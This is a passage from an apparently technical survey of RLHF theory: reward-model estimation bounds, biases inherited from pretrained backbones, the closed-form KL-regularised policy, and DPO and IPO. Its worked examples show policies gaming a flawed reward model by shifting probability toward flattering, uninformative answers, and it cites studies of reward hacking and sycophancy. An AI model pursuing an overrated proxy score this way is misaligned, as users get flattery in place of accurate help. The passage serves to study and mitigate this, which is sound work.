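Under stronger assumptions, theory can say when the estimate is safe to use. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that r⋆(x, y) = θ⋆ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known and fixed list of d features. These could be the final vector of a frozen language model. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the features and weights are bounded. Let θ̂ be the weights that maximise the likelihood of n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small regularisation term,

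‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

where C is a constant. The square of the left side is the average, over the labelled pairs, of the squared error in the predicted reward gap. The estimate therefore converges on the differences that annotators judged. The bound does not limit the error in the weight of a feature that never differed within a pair.

For 4,096 features and a million comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.064. Dividing by γ weakens the bound, because γ shrinks roughly exponentially as the permitted size of the rewards grows. If rewards can be as large as 5, the division multiplies the bound by about 150.

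Zhu and colleagues then prove that convergence in this sense does not guarantee a good policy. They construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons greater than one.

Suppose annotators compare answer A with answer B 10,000 times, and the model correctly learns that A is better by 0.5. They compare a third answer, C, with B only once. C is really worse than B by 2, but it still wins that comparison with probability σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. If it does, maximum likelihood puts C as far above B as the bounds allow, say by 3. The policy then picks C, which is 2.5 worse than A. The expected regret is about 0.30, and a million more comparisons between A and B would not reduce it.

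A pessimistic estimator avoids this mistake. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward across all weights θ that are plausible given the data. With linear rewards, this score equals the ordinary estimate minus a penalty that grows as coverage of the policy's features gets worse. Suppose the penalty is 4/√m for an answer that annotators have compared with B m times. A's lead over B falls from 0.5 to 0.46 and C's falls from 3 to −1, so the policy picks A.

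A pessimistic reward is very unlikely to overrate the response it scores highest, so the only remaining source of regret in the inequality is underrating the best response. The guarantee therefore requires the data to cover the features of the best policy's responses, but not those of every other response. With good coverage, regret falls in proportion to √(d/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. But if C had been the best answer, a pessimistic policy would have needed more than one comparison to choose it.

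The result does not directly apply to standard reward models, whose developers train the features along with the final weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly with a neural network. They regard the penalty for moving away from the reference model as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy closer to text that the data cover.

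They also compare two ways of using rankings. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, gives an estimate that converges, but fitting the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking gives one with lower variance when there are many rankings. The second method uses the same labels more efficiently, but it still needs coverage.

### Guarantees for networks

Sun and colleagues replace the linear reward with an unknown smooth function of a known embedding, which turns each prompt and response into d numbers between 0 and 1. They fit a multilayer network to this function using the Bradley–Terry loss. Their theorem bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured by a KL divergence with a cap on extreme values, by a constant times φ_n · L · log²(n). Here L is the number of layers. Apart from a factor of at most 8 when α = 0, φ_n equals

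n^( −(1+α)q / ((1+α)q + d) )

where q is the smoothness of the function, roughly how many times it can be differentiated, and α is a regularity constant. (Sun and colleagues write β for smoothness.) With q = 2 and α = 0, the factor is n^(−2/(2+d)). The table gives its value for a million comparisons, next to the corresponding factor for a linear reward. The two bounds measure different errors, so the useful comparison is how each changes with d.

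| Features, d | Network: n^(−2/(2+d)) | Increase in data needed to halve it | Linear: √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 64 times | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.76 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ times | 0.010 |
| 768 | 0.965 | about 10¹¹⁶ times | 0.028 |
| 4,096 | 0.993 | about 10⁶¹⁷ times | 0.064 |

The last two sizes are realistic. Liu, Shi and Sun list final vectors of 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. At 4,096 dimensions, a million comparisons reduce the factor by less than 1%.

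The logarithm makes the full bound even weaker. The product n^(−2/(2+d)) · log²(n) rises until log(n) reaches 2 + d, then falls. In 10 dimensions, it starts to fall at about 163,000 comparisons. In 4,096 dimensions, it starts to fall at about 10¹⁷⁸⁰, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the error for any dataset that could exist. Greater smoothness would help, but q would have to be about 819 instead of 2 to match the 10-dimensional rate in 4,096 dimensions.

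The theorem establishes that the estimate converges in principle, provided that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and that training comes close enough to the lowest possible loss. Sun and colleagues assume the loss is close to the minimum because they consider it unrealistic for a fitted network to reach the global minimum. The result therefore deals with estimation error and assumes that approximation and optimisation errors are under control. The bound also covers the worst case among functions that meet the conditions, and real rewards may be much easier to learn. The theorem does not explain why reward models predict many held-out preferences correctly.

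The theorem by Sun and colleagues uses the full size of the embedding, d. A common and plausible reply is that only a few features matter. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a thin surface within the full space. If that surface had 10 dimensions, a rate like the one in the first row of the table might apply. But Zhu and colleagues do not measure the dimension, and the theorem would need to be extended before the smaller number could replace d.

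Even if the reply is right, it applies only to responses on the surface. A policy trained to increase its score can produce responses off the surface, and comparisons between ordinary answers provide little information about how those will score. Reward models may also succeed because a pretrained backbone makes the reward nearly linear in its features, in which case 4,096 features would be manageable. But when developers train the backbone on the same comparisons, the features are no longer known in advance, and neither theorem applies.

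### What the network uses where labels are silent

A reward model is likely to give weight to features that are easy to compute and common in preferred answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, politeness and agreement with the user among the features that can raise a score without a causal link to success at the task. Some are hard to separate from quality. A longer answer, for example, may be more complete, so a developer who finds that scores rise with length cannot tell from that correlation alone whether the reward model has learned a shortcut or a real preference.

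Some tests avoid this ambiguity by fixing the intended answer in advance. Elle used BBQ, a set of 31,372 question-and-answer items about social stereotypes, to test the seven open reward models from the earlier comparison of opinions. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question asks who planted the bomb. The possible answers are the Muslim, the Christian, or unknown. In one version the text doesn't show who did it, and in another the Christian man confesses. The answer with the highest reward counts as the model's choice. Elle found that the models had different social biases, even though all seven had scored well on RewardBench. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore behave differently elsewhere. Elle also cites studies from 2025 that found biases related to dialect and to prefixes, which suggests that wording can affect scores independently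 of content.

The clearest evidence about inductive bias concerns the pretrained backbone. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then analysed the scores using a validated list of 263 words related to agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "love" and "friends").

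When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

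The same difference appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, including the pretrained versions without instruction training. The reward models therefore probably did not learn it from preference labels.

In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and data. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during roughly the first third of training. After that it stayed about the same.

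The researchers tested one-word answers to abstract questions because a program can score every possible answer, but a reward model might behave differently on a page of advice. They report that earlier searches for high-scoring longer answers found the same qualitative patterns. Their training runs used low-rank adaptation, which limits how much training can change the backbone and might preserve more of its biases than full training would. The results show that two developers with identical labels can get different rewards because they started from different language models. The questions have no correct answer, so the results don't show that "Love" or "Freedom" is an error.

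### Changing the reward model's training

More preference data reduced the inherited difference in some of these experiments. Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of models on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the samples grew, and they estimate that mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the data made little difference. But when they started from Alibaba's Qwen, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either Llama or Gemma. The number needed may depend on the starting model, and values other than the two studied here may need more data.

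Hidden-state regularisation is a penalty that, like an added text-prediction loss, helps the backbone keep what it learned in pretraining. The Generalizable Reward Models method uses it to improve generalisation, but it could also preserve unwanted values. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based versions of these models even after training on more than 630,000 preferences. They did not train matching models without the penalty, so it is only a possible cause of the gap.

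A developer can counter a particular shortcut with counterfactual data, which change one feature of an answer while keeping the others fixed. In the example with accuracy and length, the developer could write versions in which the more accurate answer is two units shorter. If these make up half the data, the steps that raise the weight on length cancel those that lower it, and gradient descent puts all the weight on accuracy. For agreement with the user, the developer could add pairs in which the better answer corrects a false claim and the worse one accepts it.

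The method requires developers to know which feature to vary, and they can overcorrect. If readers want longer answers to some questions, training data in which length never matters would remove that preference from the reward. It is also unclear how well such changes to the data counter biases from pretraining. Christian and colleagues list data reweighting, augmentation and debiasing among the measures that still need to be developed.

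Developers can also improve coverage by choosing which pairs to label. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that estimate how much each possible comparison would reveal. For a linear reward, a pair with preference probability p and feature difference Δφ contributes

p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

to an information matrix. One approach selects the set of pairs for which the determinant of the total is largest. If 100 pairs all have the difference (1, 2), the determinant is zero, because they cannot separate accuracy from length. Leaving out the factor p(1 − p), replacing one of them with a pair whose difference is (1, −2) raises the determinant to 1,584, and an even split raises it to 40,000. The annotation budget is the same in all three cases.

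With a deep network, this calculation relies on a local approximation to the reward model, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that the quality of such approximations has not been fully studied. The choice of pairs also depends on the features the current network computes. If two answers differ only in ways those features do not capture, Δφ is zero and the method treats the pair as uninformative.

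## What a policy becomes when it maximises a learned reward

The policy that maximises J(π), the expected learned reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact formula in terms of the reference model, the reward and β. We can therefore calculate the effect of reward errors on this policy without choosing a training algorithm.

### The closed-form policy

If the policy can assign any probabilities to any responses, each prompt is a separate problem. For one prompt, the objective is

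Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

with the sum running over all responses. Since r equals β · log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / ( π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ).

The product π₀ · e^(r/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its actual sum Z(x) and divide by it to get

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

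The objective then becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_r ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation. It requires Z(x) to be finite, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states explicitly. This condition always holds if responses have a maximum length.

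For the moon-landing prompt with learned rewards 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 0.5, the formula gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. This policy scores 1.31, while the policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 scored 1.16. The difference equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses this identity.

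*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

No one can compute Z(x) exactly for real text, because the sum has a term for every possible response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates π_r by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model and reweighting them by their exponentiated rewards. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a response with a probability of one in a million, however high its reward. Training a network also only approximates π_r, because all prompts share the same parameters and training stops after a finite number of steps.

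### How an error becomes a probability

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π_r(y | x) / π_r(y′ | x) = [ π₀(y | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ] · e^( (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β ).

This is why adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy. The policy depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. If annotators' noise has scale s and fitting recovers r⋆/s, the policy is the one that r⋆ would produce with a KL weight of s · β.

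Errors in the reward also enter through the exponent. Overrating a response by d, relative to the others, multiplies its odds against them by exp(d/β). An error of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the other responses all have a learned reward of 0, a response with reference probability p gets half of the policy's probability once its reward reaches about β · log(1/p). At β = 0.1, a response that the reference model gives once in a million samples needs a reward of only about 1.4.

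As β grows, the policy approaches the reference model. As β falls to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response that has nonzero probability under the reference model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes these limits and notes that the policies in between achieve the best possible trade-off between learned reward and KL divergence. These policies may not achieve the best trade-off between true reward and KL divergence.

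### One overrated answer

Suppose the reference model has three possible answers to the moon-landing prompt: a description of the rocket's stages (probability 0.50), a description of the white suits (0.49), and flattery that contains no information (0.01). Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0 respectively. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flattery 5.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 148.4, which gives 0.50, 1.33 and 1.48. Dividing each product by their sum, 3.32, gives the policy in the third row below.

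| β | Rocket | White suits | Flattery | Average learned reward | Average true reward | True reward if trained on r⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2.64 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.92 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The learned reward rises in every row. The true reward peaks near β = 2 and drops below its starting value at about β = 1.2. Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the rocket answer to the white-suits answer, where the reward model is right. The flattering answer starts with so little probability that even a large multiplier has little effect at first.

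The turning point follows from a general rule. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimisation. Differentiating the closed form gives

d/dt E[ r⋆ ] = Cov( r⋆, r )

where both the average and the covariance are taken under the current policy. Further optimisation raises the true reward for as long as the two rewards are positively correlated over the responses that the policy now gives. In the example, the covariance is 0.23 under the reference model and −0.66 at β = 1. A reward model can therefore correlate well with human judgement on the reference model's responses and badly on the optimised policy's.

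*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under very general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or has a single peak as optimisation gets stronger. For the policies here, that result requires some restriction on how the learned and true rewards are related. For example, four responses could have learned rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities proportional to 1, e^(−5), e^(−20) and e^(−45). The average true reward is then 0.99 at β = 1/10, falls to 0.01 at β = 1/20 and rises back to 0.99 at β = 1/30. A single peak is certain if the true reward rises and then falls as the learned reward increases, as it does in the moon-landing example. Experiments are needed to show how real curves behave.

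### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that, in settings such as sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This holds for best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, and for a bandit that maximises reward without a penalty. But the KL-regularised policy also depends on the gaps between rewards.

Suppose a second reward model gives the three moon-landing answers 0, 1 and 1.1 instead of 0, 1 and 5. The order is the same, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answer from any set of samples with either model. Its average true reward falls from 0.90 at n = 4 to 0.37 at n = 100, because a larger sample is more likely to contain the flattering answer. But at β = 1, the KL-regularised policy has an average true reward of 0.40 with the first reward model and 0.72 with the second. A test that counts correctly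 ordered pairs would score the two models equally.

If r is an increasing function of r⋆, it ranks responses in exactly the right order. Their covariance then cannot be negative under any policy, so stronger optimisation never lowers the average true reward. The policy may still move further from the reference model than the improvement requires.

An increasing transformation of the reward can also change how hard the policy optimises on different prompts. Suppose one prompt has two answers with true rewards 0 and 1, a second prompt has two with 4 and 5, and the reward model outputs the square of the true reward. It still ranks the answers correctly, but the gaps are now 1 and 9. At β = 1, optimisation multiplies the better answer's odds by about 2.7 on the first prompt and about 8,100 on the second.

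Some methods use ranks instead of the gaps between rewards. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, with an objective that uses only each response's rank among the reference model's responses. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces the raw reward with a calibrated one between 0 and 1, which stays the same under any increasing transformation of the raw reward. If the calibrated reward is the share of reference responses that an answer beats, with ties counted as half, the three moon-landing answers get 0.25, 0.745 and 0.995. At β = 0.1, the flattering answer's probability is then multiplied by almost the same factor as with the raw reward at β = 0.5, but the average true reward is 0.80 instead of 0.02, because the white-suits answer ranks nearly as high. However, an answer's score no longer shows whether it is slightly or vastly better than the one below it.

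### The gap between two policies

Chaudhari and colleagues use the closed form to estimate how much true reward a developer loses by training on the learned reward. They compare π_r with π⋆, the policy the same formula gives for r⋆, and measure each by its average true reward over a set of evaluation prompts. The derivation has four steps.

1. Split the evaluation prompts into those in the reward model's training data and those outside it.
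2. Write each policy's probability as π₀(y | x) times the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).
3. Replace the ratio with e^(r/β) for π_r and e^(r⋆/β) for π⋆, using a proportionality sign because this leaves out Z(x). For labelled prompts, put r⋆ in place of r.
4. Subtract. The labelled prompts cancel, which leaves

ΔJ ∝ Σ d(x) · π₀(y | x) · | e^(r⋆(x, y)/β) − e^(r(x, y)/β) | · r⋆(x, y)

where d(x) is the probability of the prompt and the sum covers every response to the unlabelled prompts.

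For labelled prompts, the substitution assumes that the reward model is exact on every possible response, but annotators label only a tiny share of those responses. Even if the training data contained a thousand comparisons between the rocket and white-suits answers to the moon-landing prompt, the reward model could still give the flattering answer a score of 5.

Leaving out Z(x) causes a larger problem, because Z(x) differs between prompts and between r and r⋆. If the moon-landing prompt is treated as unlabelled and β = 1, the only error is on the flattering answer. That answer's true reward is 0, so every term in the formula is zero, but the real gap is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32. The gap arises because overrating the flattering answer raises the normalising sum from 1.84 to 3.32, which reduces the white-suits answer's share.

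The formula's value also changes when the rewards change in ways that affect neither policy. Adding 1 to all the true and learned rewards in the example leaves the gap at 0.32, but the formula now gives 4.0. If the learned reward is the true reward plus 1, the two policies are identical, but the formula gives 2.3. The gap therefore cannot be proportional to the formula's value.

Keeping the normalising sums gives an exact expression for each prompt:

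Σ π₀(y | x) · [ e^(r⋆(x, y)/β) / Z⋆(x) − e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) ] · r⋆(x, y)

where Z⋆(x) is the sum for r⋆. The average has to include labelled prompts as well. Even this gap can be negative. If the learned reward is twice the true one, π_r has an average true reward of 0.88 at β = 1 and π⋆ has 0.72, because π_r moves further from the reference model.

Including the KL penalty in the loss avoids this ambiguity. With r⋆ as the reward, the identity from the derivation of the closed form gives a loss in the regularised objective of exactly β · KL( π_r ‖ π⋆ ), which is never negative. In the moon-landing example, this loss is 1.65, of which 0.32 is lost true reward and 1.33 is extra KL penalty.

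Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound this loss in terms that a developer can influence. For any distribution ρ from which the developer draws responses to label, and with β as the KL weight,

loss ≤ (1 / 2β) · C · Var_ρ( r⋆ − r ).

The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under an optimised policy to its probability under ρ, across the optimised policies for all rewards on the line from r to r⋆. With labels drawn from the reference model, the variance of the error in the example is only 0.25, but C is 45, because the policy gives the flattering answer 45 times as often as the reference model does. The bound is 5.5, and the actual loss is 1.65. If the labels cover the three answers evenly, C falls to 2.2. The variance rises to 5.6 because a third of the labels now reveal the error, and refitting the reward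 model can then reduce it.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also analyse a case with one good output and K bad ones that the reward model overrates, where each label corrects the reward only for the output it belongs to. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, which together make up 1% of the reference model's outputs, the reward model scores each of them 1 point above the good one, and β = 0.1. Their theorem implies that even with 7,000 labels on the reference model's outputs, the trained policy gives a bad output at least 96% of the time, with 95% confidence. About 1,540 labels are enough if the developer samples outputs from the policy optimised against the current reward, with extra weight on that policy's less likely outputs. These counts are illustrative, because a real reward model generalises from its labels. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, however, this sampling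 method also reduced reward hacking where labels on the reference model's outputs did not. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the current one, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this.

Two conclusions from Chaudhari and colleagues' analysis still hold after the correction. Reward errors have an effect proportional to their exponential, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. A larger β reduces this effect, but also loses some of the improvement that an accurate reward would bring.

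### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the closed form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior over responses, e^(r/β) is the likelihood, Z(x) is the probability of the evidence and π_r is the posterior. (This prior is separate from the one over the reward model's parameters.)

To make this interpretation exact, they define an event O, such as "the text is inoffensive", and let r(x, y) be the log probability of O given prompt x and response y. For the moon-landing prompt, O could be "a six-year-old understands the answer". Suppose the three answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a child would understand them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the answers given that the child understands are 0.15, 0.36 and 0.48. The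 KL-regularised policy with β = 1 has the same distribution. For any other policy, J(π) is a lower bound on log P(O), so maximising J is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even when many others are good. The reading also separates two failures: choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models. But the two descriptions share the same objective and optimum, so choosing between them does not change what a correctly trained policy does.

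As an account of RLHF, the Bayesian reading depends on several assumptions:

- **The reward is a log-probability.** It must never be positive, or e^r would exceed 1. Subtracting a constant fixes the sign without changing the policy, but a Bradley–Terry score is still a relative utility, and comparisons do not show the probability of any event O.
- **β has a meaning.** Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and absorb other values into the reward. With β = 0.1, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent observations had all given the same evidence. They concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings.
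- **The reference model is a suitable prior.** Its probabilities reflect how often it would write a text, which may have little to do with how likely the text is to be good.
- **The likelihood is correct.** Bayes' rule takes the flattering answer's score of 5 at face value and raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.45. An uncertain reward would need its own probability distribution, which the formula does not contain.

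Korbak and colleagues also leave open why, in Anthropic's experiments, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The closed form may partly explain this. If learned rewards under the reference model follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v, then π_r raises the average reward by v/β at a KL divergence of v/(2β²), so the gain is √(2v · KL). This relation holds across optimal policies with different values of β, whereas the experiments followed policies during training.

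## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

The closed form gives the policy that maximises a given reward, and the same equation can be solved for the reward. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

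Taking the logarithm of π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The incomputable term β · log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward differences that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β · log( π_r(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π_r(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ).

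DPO puts this difference into the reward model's loss, −log σ(Δ), and replaces π_r with the policy being trained, π_θ. The loss for one pair is

L(θ) = −log σ( β · log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ).

This is still logistic regression on preference pairs, but β · log( π_θ / π₀ ) replaces the scalar head's output. This quantity, the implicit reward, is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable.

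In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy had probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Its implicit rewards are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69, which are the original rewards minus β · log Z(x), or 1.31. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals some policy's implicit reward except for a constant that depends on the prompt, which comparisons cannot determine.

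Suppose the reference model gives the white-suits answer a probability of 0.2 and the rocket answer 0.5, and partway through training the policy gives them 0.4 and 0.3. With β = 0.5, the implicit rewards are 0.5 · log 2 ≈ 0.35 and 0.5 · log 0.6 ≈ −0.26. The gap of 0.60 predicts that people prefer the white suits 65% of the time. If the labeller did prefer them, the loss is 0.44 and the gradient is

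∇L = −β · 0.35 · ( ∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x) ).

The factor 0.35 is the probability of the opposite label under the policy's implicit reward, just as in reward-model training. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can make the language model degenerate. Real responses have tiny probabilities, but a program can work with sums of token log-probabilities instead. If an answer's log-probability rises from −120 to −117, its implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 0.3.

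### When the two methods share a solution

DPO and the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, arrive at the same policy under four conditions.

1. Both use the same comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss, the same reference model and the same β.
2. The policies that DPO can represent are exactly the optimal policies for the rewards that the reward model can represent.
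3. The loss has a minimum at finite rewards, and the data cover enough responses to determine every reward gap that affects the policy.
4. Training reaches the optimum in both methods.

Under these conditions, each reward function has the same loss as its optimal policy, so the best-fitting reward and the best-fitting policy correspond. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds for any pattern of preferences, including those that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the loss has a minimiser. If a single score misrepresents those preferences, both methods arrive at the same mistaken policy.

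Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy also gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The derivation doesn't seem to need this condition. A higher reward means only that the policy raises a response's odds relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the white suits 1% of the time and the rocket 99%, the white suits' reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.5. Both methods multiply the odds of the white suits by e² ≈ 7.4, so both give them about 7% of the time. The claim therefore conflicts with the proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

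The example does support Yang and colleagues' weaker point that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still mostly gives the answer people rejected. They add a constraint that favours policies that make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. A constraint on whole-response probabilities could have odd effects when the preferred answer is long, since every extra token lowers its probability. In the example, reducing β below about 0.22 would also make the white suits the more likely answer.

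### When every label agrees

Preference datasets often violate the requirement of a finite minimum, because when a pair of answers has only one label, the reward gap that best fits that label is infinite. The closed-form solution then gives the rejected answer zero probability for any β. The KL penalty has no effect because a finite penalty cannot offset an infinite reward gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the white suits and three people label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose the white suits. A policy that fits those labels perfectly never gives the rocket answer, although a fifth of people would have preferred it.

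Reward models have the same infinite optimum, but developers rarely reach it, because they regularise the reward model or stop its training early. Suppose they stop when the preferred answer's reward is 3 higher than the other's, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Reinforcement learning then settles at 95% for the preferred answer when β = 1 and at 73% when β = 3, so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Developers can stop DPO early too, but how far the policy moves then depends partly on the number of training steps, not only on β.

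In a small experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on three possible answers, A, B and C, with one label for each pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, the policy always gave A, at every value of β they tried.

Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). The two-stage method and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the probability of winning against responses from a fixed distribution μ, minus the KL penalty. Since that probability lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β). Up to a constant factor, the loss for one labelled pair is

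( log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_θ(y⁻ | x) ) − log( π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

Training moves the log-odds of the preferred response towards a target 0.5/β above the reference model's, and pulls them back if they overshoot. When labels on a pair disagree, the squared error is smallest at the average of their targets, so an 80–20 split lowers the target from 0.5/β to 0.3/β above the reference. The table shows how often each method's optimal policy gives the preferred answer when there are two answers, both are equally likely under the reference model, and every label agrees.

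| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, the squared loss discourages the ratio between two responses' probabilities from moving far from the reference model's ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only this ratio, so each probability can still move a long way and the KL penalty can fail in IPO as well. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested IPO with only a handful of possible answers and left tests on language models to future work.

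### Responses that nobody compared

The objection about ratios matters when the data leave out some responses a policy can give. In the example with the flattering answer, suppose people compare only the rocket and the white suits. The following two policies then have the same DPO loss.

| Policy | Rocket | White suits | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Policy 1 | 0.092 | 0.898 | 0.01 |
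| Policy 2 | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.892 |

Both policies multiply the odds of the white suits against the rocket by ten, so they have the same loss, and the same is true under IPO. Policy 2 has cut the probability of the preferred answer to a fifth of its original value. It is still the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, which is far higher for the flattery than for the other two answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many solutions in such cases. Which one training finds depends on how updating the network's shared parameters for one response changes the probabilities of others.

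Several groups have observed that DPO can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case where this happens because the class of rewards is restricted and the dataset lacks some responses. DPO extrapolates wrongly to the missing responses and lowers the probability of the preferred ones. In this case, the problem appears when β is below 1/(2 log n), where n is the number of comparisons, or about 0.054 for 10,000 comparisons. A larger β avoids the problem but keeps the policy too close to the reference model. The paper therefore proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises faster than KL when a response becomes many times more probable.

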